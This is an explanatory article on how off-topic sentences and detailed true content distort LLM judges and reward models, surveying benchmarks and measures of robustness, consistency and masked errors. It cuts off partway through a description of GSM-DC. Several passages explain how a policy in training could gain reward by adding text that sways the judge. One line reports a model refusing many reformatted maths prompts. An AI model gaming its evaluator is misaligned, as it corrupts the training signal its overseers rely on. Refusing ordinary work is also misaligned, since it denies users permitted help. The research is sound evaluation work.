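# How irrelevant detail and rich content hide errors from model judges

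## How model judges grade answers, and two ways extra content can mislead them

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers from other models. Researchers began using model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), gives both reasons. Judges now help decide which model does better on a test and, during training, which answers a model learns to produce more often.

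Content that doesn't make an answer more correct can mislead a judge in two ways. An irrelevant sentence can change the verdict, and the judge can miss a real mistake when the text around it is fluent, detailed and mostly true. An invented example shows the difference. Someone asks at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 3,000 metres, and the right answer is about 90 °C.

| Answer | Text | What an ideal judge of correctness does |
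|---|---|---|
| Bare right answer | About 90 °C. | Accepts it |
| Bare wrong answer | About 95 °C. | Rejects it |
| Wrong answer plus an off-topic sentence | About 95 °C. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Rejects it, with the same score as the bare wrong answer |
| Wrong answer plus true facts | About 95 °C. Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air, which at that height is about 30 per cent lower than at sea level. That is why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. | Rejects it, and gives credit for the explanation only if the criterion asks for one |

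### What a judge receives and returns

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives an instruction, the question and two answers, and returns the letter of the better answer or a tie. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote a typical prompt. They named the one criterion that counted, told the judge to ignore length and order, and asked for a final A, B or C. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the team ran each pair in both orders and combined the probabilities the judge gave to the three letters.

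In scoring, the judge sees one answer instead of two and returns a number, from 1 to 7 in the version that Tripathi and colleagues used. They weighted each of the seven scores by its probability, which gives a fractional score that can change even when the most likely score stays the same. A reward model, trained on preference data, also takes a question and an answer and returns one number, but it doesn't write any text. Scores and comparisons can disagree. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, and then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

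Matching adds a known correct answer to the judge's input. If that answer is "about 90 °C", the judge only has to recognize that 95 is a different number. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built its graders this way, with grades from 0 to 1 to allow partial credit, though it is now retiring them. In reference-free judging, the judge gets no known answer and has to supply the right figure from its training. This method can be used for almost any question, but it is weak where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

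*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubric marking works. A rubric lists criteria for one question, each with a weight that is positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should not. The judge (in training, the verifier) marks each criterion as met or not met. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the grade is the total weight of the wanted criteria the answer meets and the unwanted ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so it runs from 0 to 1.

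Suppose a rubric for the boiling-point question gives 5 points for a figure near 90 °C, 3 for explaining the role of air pressure and 2 for naming a practical consequence. The bare right answer and the wrong answer with true facts both earn 5 out of 10, even though the verifier has marked every criterion correctly. Adding a criterion with a weight of −4 for stating a false temperature, scored as 4 points for avoiding the error, gives the right answer 9 out of 14 and the wrong one 5 out of 14. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall score, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

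Any of these grades can steer training. In reinforcement learning, the policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to one question, the judge grades each, and the training algorithm makes the better-graded answers more likely. Scores and rubric marks can serve as rewards once they share a scale. Gunjal and colleagues used a direct score, a reference-matched score and rubric marks in turn, with sixteen answers to each question. Comparisons must first be converted into rewards. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both the share of pairwise contests that an answer wins and the points it collects in a series of knockout tournaments. Both groups trained with GRPO, an algorithm that rates each answer only relative to the others in its group. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. This division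 can turn a slight but steady weakness in the judge into a strong training signal when nothing else separates the answers. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but one contains a flourish that raises its grade by 0.05. That answer lands about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and it would land in nearly the same place if the flourish added only 0.01.

### Distraction effects and masked errors

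Tripathi and colleagues give the first failure an exact form. Write x for the question, y for the answer, p for the criterion that the judge has instructions to apply, and R(y | x, p) for its verdict. Let f be a feature with no bearing on p, and let y_f be the same answer with f added. The judge shows a distraction effect when

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

although y and y_f are equally good under p. The direction makes no difference. If the Eiffel Tower sentence costs the answer a point, that is as much a distraction effect as if it gains one. Tripathi and colleagues worked with features of style, namely a confident tone, wordiness and flattery. A distractor in the narrower sense is a piece of text with no bearing on the question, and the definition covers both.

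Whether an addition should change the grade depends on p. The Eiffel Tower sentence is irrelevant to whether 95 °C is correct, but a judge told to reward concise answers should mark it down. Researchers also have to check that the addition didn't change the answer's quality, and they have done this in different ways. In one of their tests, Tripathi and colleagues used formatting instructions, so that a simple program could check whether an answer still followed them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had a stronger model re-judge most of their edited pairs and discarded those where the better answer had changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used human annotators, which is safer but more expensive. They argue that if a model decided which edits change the right verdict, the test would be circular, because it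 would check a model against itself.

A masked error is a loss of sensitivity. Take two answers that differ only in the figure, 90 and 95, and suppose the judge tells them apart when they stand alone. Now put the same true sentences, c, around both. If the judge no longer tells them apart, c has masked the error:

R(right) ≠ R(wrong), but R(right + c) = R(wrong + c)

A proper test of the boiling-point case therefore needs a fifth answer that gives the right figure with the same facts about air pressure and pasta. Without it, a high score for the padded wrong answer could mean either that the judge missed the mistake or that it detected the mistake but gave generous credit for the explanation.

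Chen and colleagues define two probabilities that correspond to the two failures. Invariance is the chance that the verdict stays the same under an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is the chance that the verdict changes under an edit that changes the correct verdict. The size of an edit doesn't determine which kind it is, since swapping one digit can make a right answer wrong and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave the answer just as correct.

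Chen and colleagues prove that invariance and sensitivity do not limit each other. Because the two kinds of edit are separate sets of cases, one can construct a judge that keeps its verdict with any chosen probability on the first set and changes it with any chosen probability on the second. A judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Averaging the two numbers gives both of these useless judges a score of one half, so Chen and colleagues report the numbers as a pair and treat sensitivity as uninterpretable when invariance is too low.

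In the boiling-point example, one judge might reject 95 °C both on its own and beside a mention of the Eiffel Tower, but accept it among the facts about air pressure. That judge passes a test with off-topic sentences, but relevant facts can still mask an error from it. A second judge might reject 95 °C in every version but take two points off the right answer when the Eiffel Tower is mentioned. It always catches the error but still shows a distraction effect. A third might accept 95 °C in every version because it cannot identify the right figure. Its verdicts are stable, and this is not masking because the judge accepts the error even without added content.

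### Counting changed verdicts

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines four measures for such tests. The judge gives a first verdict on each item, then judges the item twice more, once unchanged and once with the addition. Accuracy before the addition is the share of first verdicts that match the known correct verdict, and accuracy after the addition is the share of verdicts on the altered items that do. The robustness rate is the share of items that get the same verdict with the addition as they did at first. The consistency rate is the share that get the same verdict when the judge sees the unchanged item again.

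A judge's accuracy can stay the same when added content changes its verdicts, and a robust judge can be inaccurate. If an added sentence makes ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right over 100 comparisons, accuracy is unchanged but the robustness rate is 80 per cent. A judge that always picks the worse answer, with or without the addition, has a robustness rate of 100 per cent and an accuracy of zero. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) accept the same property in their own stability score in *JudgeSense* because they treat correctness as a separate question.

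The robustness rate also reflects random variation in the judge's verdicts. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a judge may return different verdicts on identical input. A robustness rate of 85 per cent means that the addition changed roughly one verdict in seven if the consistency rate is 99 per cent, but it shows almost no effect if the consistency rate is 86 per cent. For GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, Ye and colleagues measured a robustness rate of 0.846 against made-up citations and a consistency rate of 0.856 on the same type of data. Without the consistency rate, the robustness rate would suggest that fake citations had fooled the judge about 15 times in 100.

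Subtracting one rate from the other corrects the problem only for judges that are already fairly consistent. A judge that picks between two answers at random agrees with itself half the time, with or without the addition, so the difference is zero, just as it is for a perfectly robust judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a similar problem in a study that changed the wording of the judge's instructions and left the answers alone. In a pilot they discarded, a wrong setting made the judge so erratic that the noise could have hidden the whole effect. They now decline to interpret any result where the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90 per cent of repeats, which seems a sensible rule for tests that add content to answers too.

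Zhou and colleagues instead measure the share of originally right verdicts that turn wrong after the addition, so a judge gets no credit for being consistently wrong. Because random variation can also turn right verdicts wrong, they report flips in the other direction too. Random variation alone should produce about as many wrong-to-right flips as right-to-wrong ones, so a clear surplus of right-to-wrong flips shows that the addition is influencing the verdicts.

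The grading scale also affects the results. A drop from 7 to 6 counts as a change on a scale of 1 to 7, but it may not show up when a judge answers only "correct" or "incorrect". The same judge can also have quite different invariance and sensitivity under a strict pass mark than under a lenient one. Chen and colleagues therefore ask every judge for a graded score, apply the cut-off themselves, and compare the judges' sensitivity at equal invariance. They show that otherwise the judge with the higher measured sensitivity can be the worse judge.

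### Judgment bias and judgment error

Zhou and colleagues object to earlier work that classifies all wrong verdicts as bias. They treat the verdict as depending on three things: the quality of the answers, their irrelevant attributes (tone, length, formatting), and the context in which the judge sees them, such as their order, though only quality should count. Judgment bias occurs when the attributes or the context change the verdict while quality stays fixed. In judgment error, the judge fails to estimate the quality itself because it lacks the knowledge or the reasoning ability.

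One of their examples is an answer that says the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36, and then adds a correct definition of a square root. A judge that prefers this answer has overlooked a false multiplication. Zhou and colleagues class this as an error, whereas Ye and colleagues had earlier listed overlooking fallacies among their twelve biases. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reference answer or a more capable judge should help with an error of knowledge, but there is no obvious reason why either would correct a bias toward confident prose.

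Masked errors straddle this line. A judge that rejects a bare "95 °C" can evidently estimate that part of the quality, so ignorance does not explain why it accepts the same figure among facts about air pressure. Those facts are true and on topic, and many criteria would reward them, so they are not plainly an irrelevant attribute. They may be part of the answer's quality, in which case the fault lies in how the judge combines the parts, letting a sound explanation make up for a false temperature. Or the judge may be responding to the look of detail, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues call concreteness bias, a preference for answers with specific figures and technical terms. Which explanation fits depends on the criterion p. The added facts are irrelevant by definition if p is only "gives the correct temperature", which makes the masked error a distraction effect as well, but not if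 p is "overall quality".

Testing a judge on the wrong answer alone shows whether extra content hid the error. The square-root case would count as a masked error only if the judge rejects a plain "7". In the boiling-point case, a judge that accepts 95 °C alone has made an ordinary judgment error, while for one that rejects it alone but accepts it with the added facts, those facts have masked the error. This seems odd, because the added facts include the drop in air pressure, which is enough, with a table of boiling points, to work out that the correct answer is 90 °C.

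## Off-topic sentences placed next to an answer

The simplest test for a distraction effect puts an irrelevant sentence next to one of two answers and checks whether the judge's preference changes. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) made this one of the six bias tests in CoBBLEr, the benchmark they presented in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They collected models' answers to 50 questions, paired them up, and asked 16 models to pick the more coherent answer in each pair. The answers appeared under invented names such as System Star and System Square. In the distraction test, the prompt also contained a sentence about one of the two systems, such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples".

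Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A judge that picks at random will choose the named system both times in about a quarter of cases, so Koo and colleagues looked for judges that did so more than 25 per cent of the time. In a separate test, they replaced the sentence about fruit with one citing a made-up majority ("85% believe that System Star is better").

| Judge | Parameters | Favoured the system in the irrelevant sentence (%) | Favoured the system with the fake majority (%) |
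|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 12B | 82 | 72 |
| Alpaca | 13B | 81 | 75 |
| Vicuna | 13B | 78 | 81 |
| InstructGPT | 175B | 54 | 85 |
| MPT | 7B | 52 | 95 |
| OLMo | 7B | 46 | 83 |
| Falcon | 40B | 40 | 28 |
| WizardLM | 7B | 27 | 76 |
| Baize | 7B | 24 | 82 |
| Cohere | 54B | 14 | 82 |
| Koala | 7B | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT | 175B | 6 | 86 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral | 7B | 2 | 54 |
| Llama | 65B | 1 | 0 |
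| GPT-4 | not public | 0 | 0 |

Half of the judges were above the threshold. Llama, Llama 2 and Koala often failed to return a usable verdict, so their low scores don't show that they resisted the irrelevant sentences. For Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant, the fruit sentence and the fake majority worked about equally well, which suggests that mentioning the system's name was enough. ChatGPT, Cohere and Mistral mostly resisted the fruit sentence but often followed the fake majority, so the sentence's claim mattered for them. Human annotators favoured the system named in the irrelevant sentence 35 per cent of the time, which is also above the threshold but less than half of Vicuna's figure.

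All of these judges are now old, and the measure detects only a bias towards the system named in the sentence. If the sentence made a judge less likely to choose that system, the judge would score below 25 per cent and pass, so GPT-4's score of zero doesn't prove that the sentence had no effect.

### Changed verdicts beyond chance

Ye and colleagues counted changes in both directions. Their off-topic sentence, which was also in the instructions, said that one of the answers loves eating pasta, especially with homemade tomato sauce. They used 439 pairs from preference data, in which one answer is better, but often only slightly. The table compares each judge's robustness rate with the sentence to its consistency rate without it.

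| Judge | Robustness to the pasta sentence | Consistency on the same data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4o | 0.790 | 0.925 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.729 | 0.856 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2 | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.119 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.070 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.878 | 0.915 | 0.037 |

The off-topic sentence therefore changed between 4 and 19 more verdicts per 100 than repetition alone did. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reran these tests on newer judges and found an excess of between 1 and 6 per 100. It counts an effect as a bias only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies above 5 per 100, and at most one of its eight distraction results meets that criterion. Newer judges seem harder to distract, though most still show a small effect.

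Ye and colleagues also took 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions and had a model lengthen one answer in each pair without adding information. Robustness was 0.884 for Qwen2, 0.887 for GLM-4, 0.900 for ChatGPT, 0.915 for GPT-4-Turbo, 0.952 for Claude 3.5 and 0.977 for GPT-4o. Consistency was 0.970 or higher for all six, so lengthening changed roughly 2 to 11 more verdicts in 100 than chance did. Ye and colleagues suggest that the two answers to a factual question usually differ more in quality, which leaves less room for any addition to reverse the verdict. The results therefore don't necessarily show that padding distracts judges less than off-topic sentences do. Some judges preferred longer answers, while others marked them down.

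A third test put a logical flaw into an answer's reasoning. The robustness rates look excellent: 0.917 for ChatGPT, 0.935 for Qwen2, and between 0.969 and 0.985 for the other four. Ye and colleagues treat a high rate as good. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* takes the opposite view, that a judge ought to change its verdict when an answer breaks. Let b be the share of flaws that the judge overlooks, RR the robustness rate and CR the consistency rate. A verdict stays the same either when the judge overlooks the flaw and chance does not intervene, or when the judge reacts and a random flip cancels the reaction. That gives

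RR + CR − 1 = b(2CR − 1)

GPT-4o's robustness rate of 0.984 and consistency rate of 0.998 give a b of about 0.99, which on this reading means it missed nearly every flaw. But if the flaw was added to an answer that was already losing, GPT-4o was right to keep its verdict, and 0.984 is a good result.

Averaged over the judges, verdicts changed more when the pasta sentence was about the better answer than when it was about the worse one. This suggests that the sentence makes judges rate an answer lower. Lowering the better answer's rating can reverse the result, while lowering the worse answer's rating changes little because that answer was already losing. If judges liked the sentence, verdicts should change more when it was about the worse answer.

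### The sentence usually hurts the answer it names

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured the direction of the effect in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. Three of their five judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b (built on Llama 3.3), are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The team tested the judges on four preference sets, with two answers per question, and four factual sets, with ten options per question. Each set had 100 questions, and the results are averages of three runs.

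The distractor came right after the question and named one answer by its letter, as in "Answer B will go hiking this weekend". It named the correct answer in one condition and a wrong answer in the other. These are the judges' average accuracies.

| Question set | No sentence | Sentence about the correct answer | Sentence about a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton (preference) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
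| Orca (preference) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Python (preference) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Truthy (preference) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Maths (factual) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Chemistry (factual) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| History (factual) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Psychology (factual) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

On all four preference sets, accuracy fell when the sentence about hiking was placed next to the correct answer and rose when it was placed next to the wrong one. Random variation would not produce this pattern, because it can make a judge less accurate but would not consistently make it more accurate when the sentence is next to the wrong answer.

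The exact size of each change is less reliable. Wang and colleagues ran four bias experiments on the same sets, and the judges' average accuracy on Emerton with nothing added ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 across them, so a shift of a few points from the "no sentence" column could easily be noise. Comparing the two distractor columns with each other avoids that baseline. The gap between them is 27 points on Emerton, 14 on Orca, 10 on Truthy and 8 on Python.

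Reasoning seems to help. On Emerton, a sentence about the correct answer lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 30 points and that of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, by only 12. Llama 3.3 lost 20 points, and its reasoning counterpart, R1-70b, lost 4. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning counterpart in the study, lost 24. On Orca, DeepSeek-V3 lost 20 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 6, while Llama 3.3 lost 16 and R1-70b lost 1.

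Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 18 per cent, from 0.68 to 0.56, and contrast this with changes of no more than 4 per cent on the factual sets. The first figure is a relative decrease, but the second is in percentage points. The largest change on the factual sets was in history, where accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.70, a relative decrease of about 5 per cent. The fair comparison is 12 points against 4, or 18 per cent against 5. DeepSeek-R1 is still steadier on factual questions, but by less than the paper implies.

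On the factual sets, the averages never moved by more than 3 points. This may be partly because of the format. If a judge rejects the wrong answer out of two, it must choose the right one, but with ten options it can still choose any of eight other wrong ones. That can't explain why a sentence about the correct option had so little effect, however. More likely, a judge that can work out the answer needs other cues less. The task was also closer to taking an exam than to comparing two pieces of writing, so the result may not apply to grading long factual answers.

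GPT-4o also changed its chemistry answer in about six cases out of ten after the hiking sentence was added, even though its accuracy stayed between 0.26 and 0.30. With accuracy that low, many of its answers are probably guesses, which would change on a second attempt anyway. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model repeats its answer when the prompt is unchanged, so we can't tell how many of the changes the hiking sentence caused.

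Some judges in CoBBLEr favoured the named system four times out of five, whereas most of the much stronger judges that Wang and colleagues tested moved away from it. The most susceptible judges in CoBBLEr were small models from 2023, and they may simply have chosen whichever name the prompt repeated. By Koo and colleagues' standard, a judge that moves away from the named system does not count as distracted, even if the shift makes a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

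In individual cases, an off-topic sentence can still push a model towards or away from an option. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about where a pear was at the start of a story. The prompt said that answer A would go hiking. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described this as seemingly unrelated and possibly a typo, but the model then chose A, which was wrong. This example goes against their averages. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which is about training models to resist such cues, reports a similar case. A model correctly answered a question on whether a toxicologist may testify at a murder trial, but switched to the wrong option when a remark about someone who practises karate was added to that option.

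With a reasonably strong judge, then, a plainly off-topic sentence will lower a model's reward in training more often than raise it. Such sentences still add noise to the grades. In these experiments, the remark was in the prompt and the answer was unchanged, so there was no sensible reason to lower the grade, yet the judges' average accuracy on Emerton fell by 18 points. Similar material in a real grading prompt, such as leftover text from a web page or a stray comment about one of the candidates, could lead a judge to mark down a good answer for something its author didn't write.

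### An irrelevant paragraph inside the answer

A policy has no control over the judge's instructions and can only add text to its own answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They had a judge compare two answers, took the one it rejected, and attached a paragraph about how the assistant loves pasta, French macarons and Japanese matcha ice cream. The same judge then compared the pair again. In a second version, a model instead lengthened the rejected answer with on-topic but redundant sentences. They measured how often the judge agreed with human preferences.

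The paper tests both attacks on three small open models with 7 billion parameters each. For Llemma, it prints the same figures for the results without an attack and the results with the irrelevant paragraph, so they are unusable. The table shows agreement for the other two models on the main question types, except for Mistral's maths results, which rest on fewer than 100 comparisons.

| Judge and question type | No attack (%) | On-topic lengthening (%) | Irrelevant paragraph (%) |
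|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, programming | 67.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5, maths | 66.5 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5, factual | 68.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| Mistral, programming | 58.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 |
| Mistral, factual | 53.0 | 51.1 | 55.2 |

In the table, Qwen2.5's agreement fell by 2 to 8 points and Mistral's agreement on factual questions rose with the irrelevant paragraph, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the attacks greatly reduce agreement. More notably, text about macarons lowered Qwen2.5's agreement about as much as on-topic padding did.

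This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. If an irrelevant paragraph only hurt the answer that contained it, a rejected answer would stay rejected and agreement wouldn't change. Some rejected answers must therefore have won the second time. Perhaps these weak judges favored the extra length, whatever the added text was about. But a judge may also reverse its verdict when it is given an unchanged pair again, and Zhang and colleagues don't report rerunning unchanged pairs.

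Agreement with humans is also an insensitive measure of reversals. Suppose a judge agrees with humans on a share a of the pairs, and a share q of its verdicts flips, with right and wrong verdicts equally likely to flip. Agreement then falls by q(2a − 1). For Qwen2.5 on programming, a loss of 4 points corresponds to about 12 flipped verdicts in 100. For Mistral on factual questions, where a is 0.53, flipping even half of all verdicts would lower agreement by only 3 points. Mistral's steady agreement therefore doesn't show that it resisted either attack.

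The groups of questions weren't the same in each condition either, because the judge itself sorted the questions into types, and its sorting changed with each attack. Mistral classed 7,660 comparisons as programming when there was no attack and 10,068 when the irrelevant paragraph was added. Zhang and colleagues tested one stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed with humans 78 per cent of the time, but they tested it only without an attack. Their results are reasonable evidence that small judges are unreliable here, but little evidence about the judges that a leading laboratory would use.

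The paper mainly proposes a method for correcting verdicts afterwards, without changing the judge. A reward model converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Subtracting the rejected answer's vector from the preferred answer's gives a direction representing what the judge treated as an improvement. The method matches a chosen share of the judge's verdicts to human-confirmed comparisons, picking the pairs with the most similar directions, and reverses verdicts that match poorly. On the maths questions with the irrelevant paragraph, this raised Qwen2.5's agreement from 58.2 to 71.7 per cent. Agreement rose by 2 points on programming but fell by 2 on the largest group of questions.

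The correction can also sharply reduce agreement with humans. The user has to choose what share of the judge's verdicts to match, so they need to know roughly how often the judge is right. In one test without an attack, the judge agreed with humans 78 per cent of the time. Matching 90 per cent of its verdicts raised agreement to 81 per cent, but matching half of them lowered it to 62 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model with a small general-purpose text encoder, the method reversed every verdict and agreement fell from 69 to 31 per cent.

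### Warnings, reflection and worked examples

A simpler approach is to tell the judge to ignore irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first warned the judge about four biases and included advice to stay on topic and "filter out the noise". The second asked the judge to reflect on whether it was biased and to adjust if so, without naming any bias. The third gave five worked examples for each bias. One example contains a question about what kind of bond forms when atoms share electrons, a digression about the life of the chemist Gilbert Lewis, and an explanation of why the digression has no bearing on the answer. The accuracies below are for three of the judges on the Truthy set.

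| Judge | The sentence is about | No addition | Warnings | Reflection | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | the correct answer | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | the wrong answer | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| R1-70b | the correct answer | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| R1-70b | the wrong answer | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | the correct answer | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
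| DeepSeek-R1 | the wrong answer | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Llama 3.3 is the most informative case because it had the largest gap between the two conditions, 28 points. With warnings and reflection, the gap was 30 points. The examples almost closed it, bringing accuracy to 0.59 and 0.58. Accuracy rose in one condition and fell in the other, as it should when a fix works, though Wang and colleagues regard such results as mixed. A sentence about the wrong answer had been inflating Llama 3.3's accuracy, and a judge that stops reacting to the sentence has to lose that gain. Its accuracy in both conditions ended up close to the 0.62 it scored on this set with no sentence.

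The two reasoning models started with small gaps, 4 and 6 points, and with 100 questions the changes are hard to tell from noise. Warnings raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in both conditions, by 6 and 4 points, so its gap narrowed by only 2 points.

The examples didn't work everywhere. On the chemistry set they raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 12 points in one condition and 9 in the other, so they seem to have helped it more with answering chemistry questions than with ignoring the sentence. GPT-4o lost 17 points on the same set when the sentence was about a wrong option. The example about chemical bonds closely resembles the test, with a question, some options and an obvious digression, so the results don't show whether it would help against a less obvious distractor.

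Failure to notice the sentence probably doesn't explain why the warnings have little effect. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for biases in a judging prompt, both identified the distraction every time. Yet when GPT-4-Turbo judged with the pasta sentence in place, its verdicts changed about 13 points more often than chance.

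## What reasoning tests with irrelevant facts show about distraction

Irrelevant text also distracts models when they solve problems. Researchers know more about this than about distraction in judges, because they can tell exactly which facts are needed to solve a maths problem.

### Word problems with one useless fact

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, created GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences, one at a time, to 100 school maths problems. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence said that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With it, three styles of prompt produced the wrong answers $96, $960 and $192. Only the $960 answer used the neighbour's 10 months, so an irrelevant fact can lead to an error even when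 the model doesn't use it in the calculation.

With one worked example in the prompt, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95 per cent of the original problems and 72 per cent of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 problems, but that is a strict standard because each problem had about 40 versions. Distraction may not explain the whole drop. Shi and colleagues had picked problems that at least one of their prompts solved in the original wording, and any change of wording could have undone some of those successes.

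Accuracy was lower when the irrelevant sentence was close to the topic of the problem (63 per cent) than when it was off-topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size (81 per cent). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72 to 78 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88 per cent.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used a better baseline in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned school math problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. They then made a second set, GSM-NoOp, by adding an irrelevant remark to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

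| Model | Accuracy without the remark (%) | Accuracy with the remark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. A more charitable explanation is that the models assume every number has a purpose, which is usually true in school problems. The wording of some irrelevant remarks encourages this assumption. One problem asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming" that prices were 10 per cent cheaper last year, and o1-preview took 10 per cent off the bill. But eight worked examples with similar useless remarks didn't help Llama 3 8B and made Phi-3 slightly worse. If the models had only been making this assumption, those examples should have corrected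 them.

### Newer models lose less on maths

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested reasoning models from 2025 on 11 sets of questions, adding a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is a passage that a model wrote to fit the question without helping to answer it. These are the results on AIME 2025, an American maths competition with problems much harder than those in GSM-NoOp.

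| Model | Nothing added (%) | Random document (%) | Random chat (%) | Hard negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning version) | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

The two strongest models lost 3 to 8 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. The smaller Qwen3 lost over 20 points in every condition. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost 15 points, more than the two strongest models lost here, but a useless remark inside the problem may be harder to ignore than a separate document.

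Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse when the answer had to come from text. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require combining several documents, its score fell from 84 to 81 with a random document and to 33 with a hard negative. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower with the random document (41) than with the hard negative (63) on the same set.

Lee and colleagues also report a drop of up to 80 per cent, but this figure depends heavily on how they average the scores. They use a harmonic mean, which one very low score can dominate. The 80 per cent comes from a small model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a retail tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean of the same 11 scores, the model's drop is 45 per cent.

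Other work from 2026 also finds that smaller and open models are more fragile. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the formatting of competition problems without adding facts. Leading models mostly coped, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, while open models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average. Open models also did worse on later problems when they solved several in one prompt, so a judge that grades a batch of answers together may grade the later ones less accurately. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added distractors to school problems in Bangla. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B, a small reasoning model, fell from 88 to 71 per cent on one set, although the model wrote nearly twice as much reasoning.

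### Varying the number of distractors

GSM-IC adds a single sentence, so it can't show how damage grows with the amount of irrelevant material. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC to measure this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* A program generates each problem in three steps:

1. It draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then picks out the path of calculations that leads to the answer. The number of steps on this path is the problem's depth.
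2. It adds distractor nodes off the path. These may depend on quantities the solution needs, but the solution never depends on them.
3. It turns the graph into sentences and shuffles the distractors among the rest.

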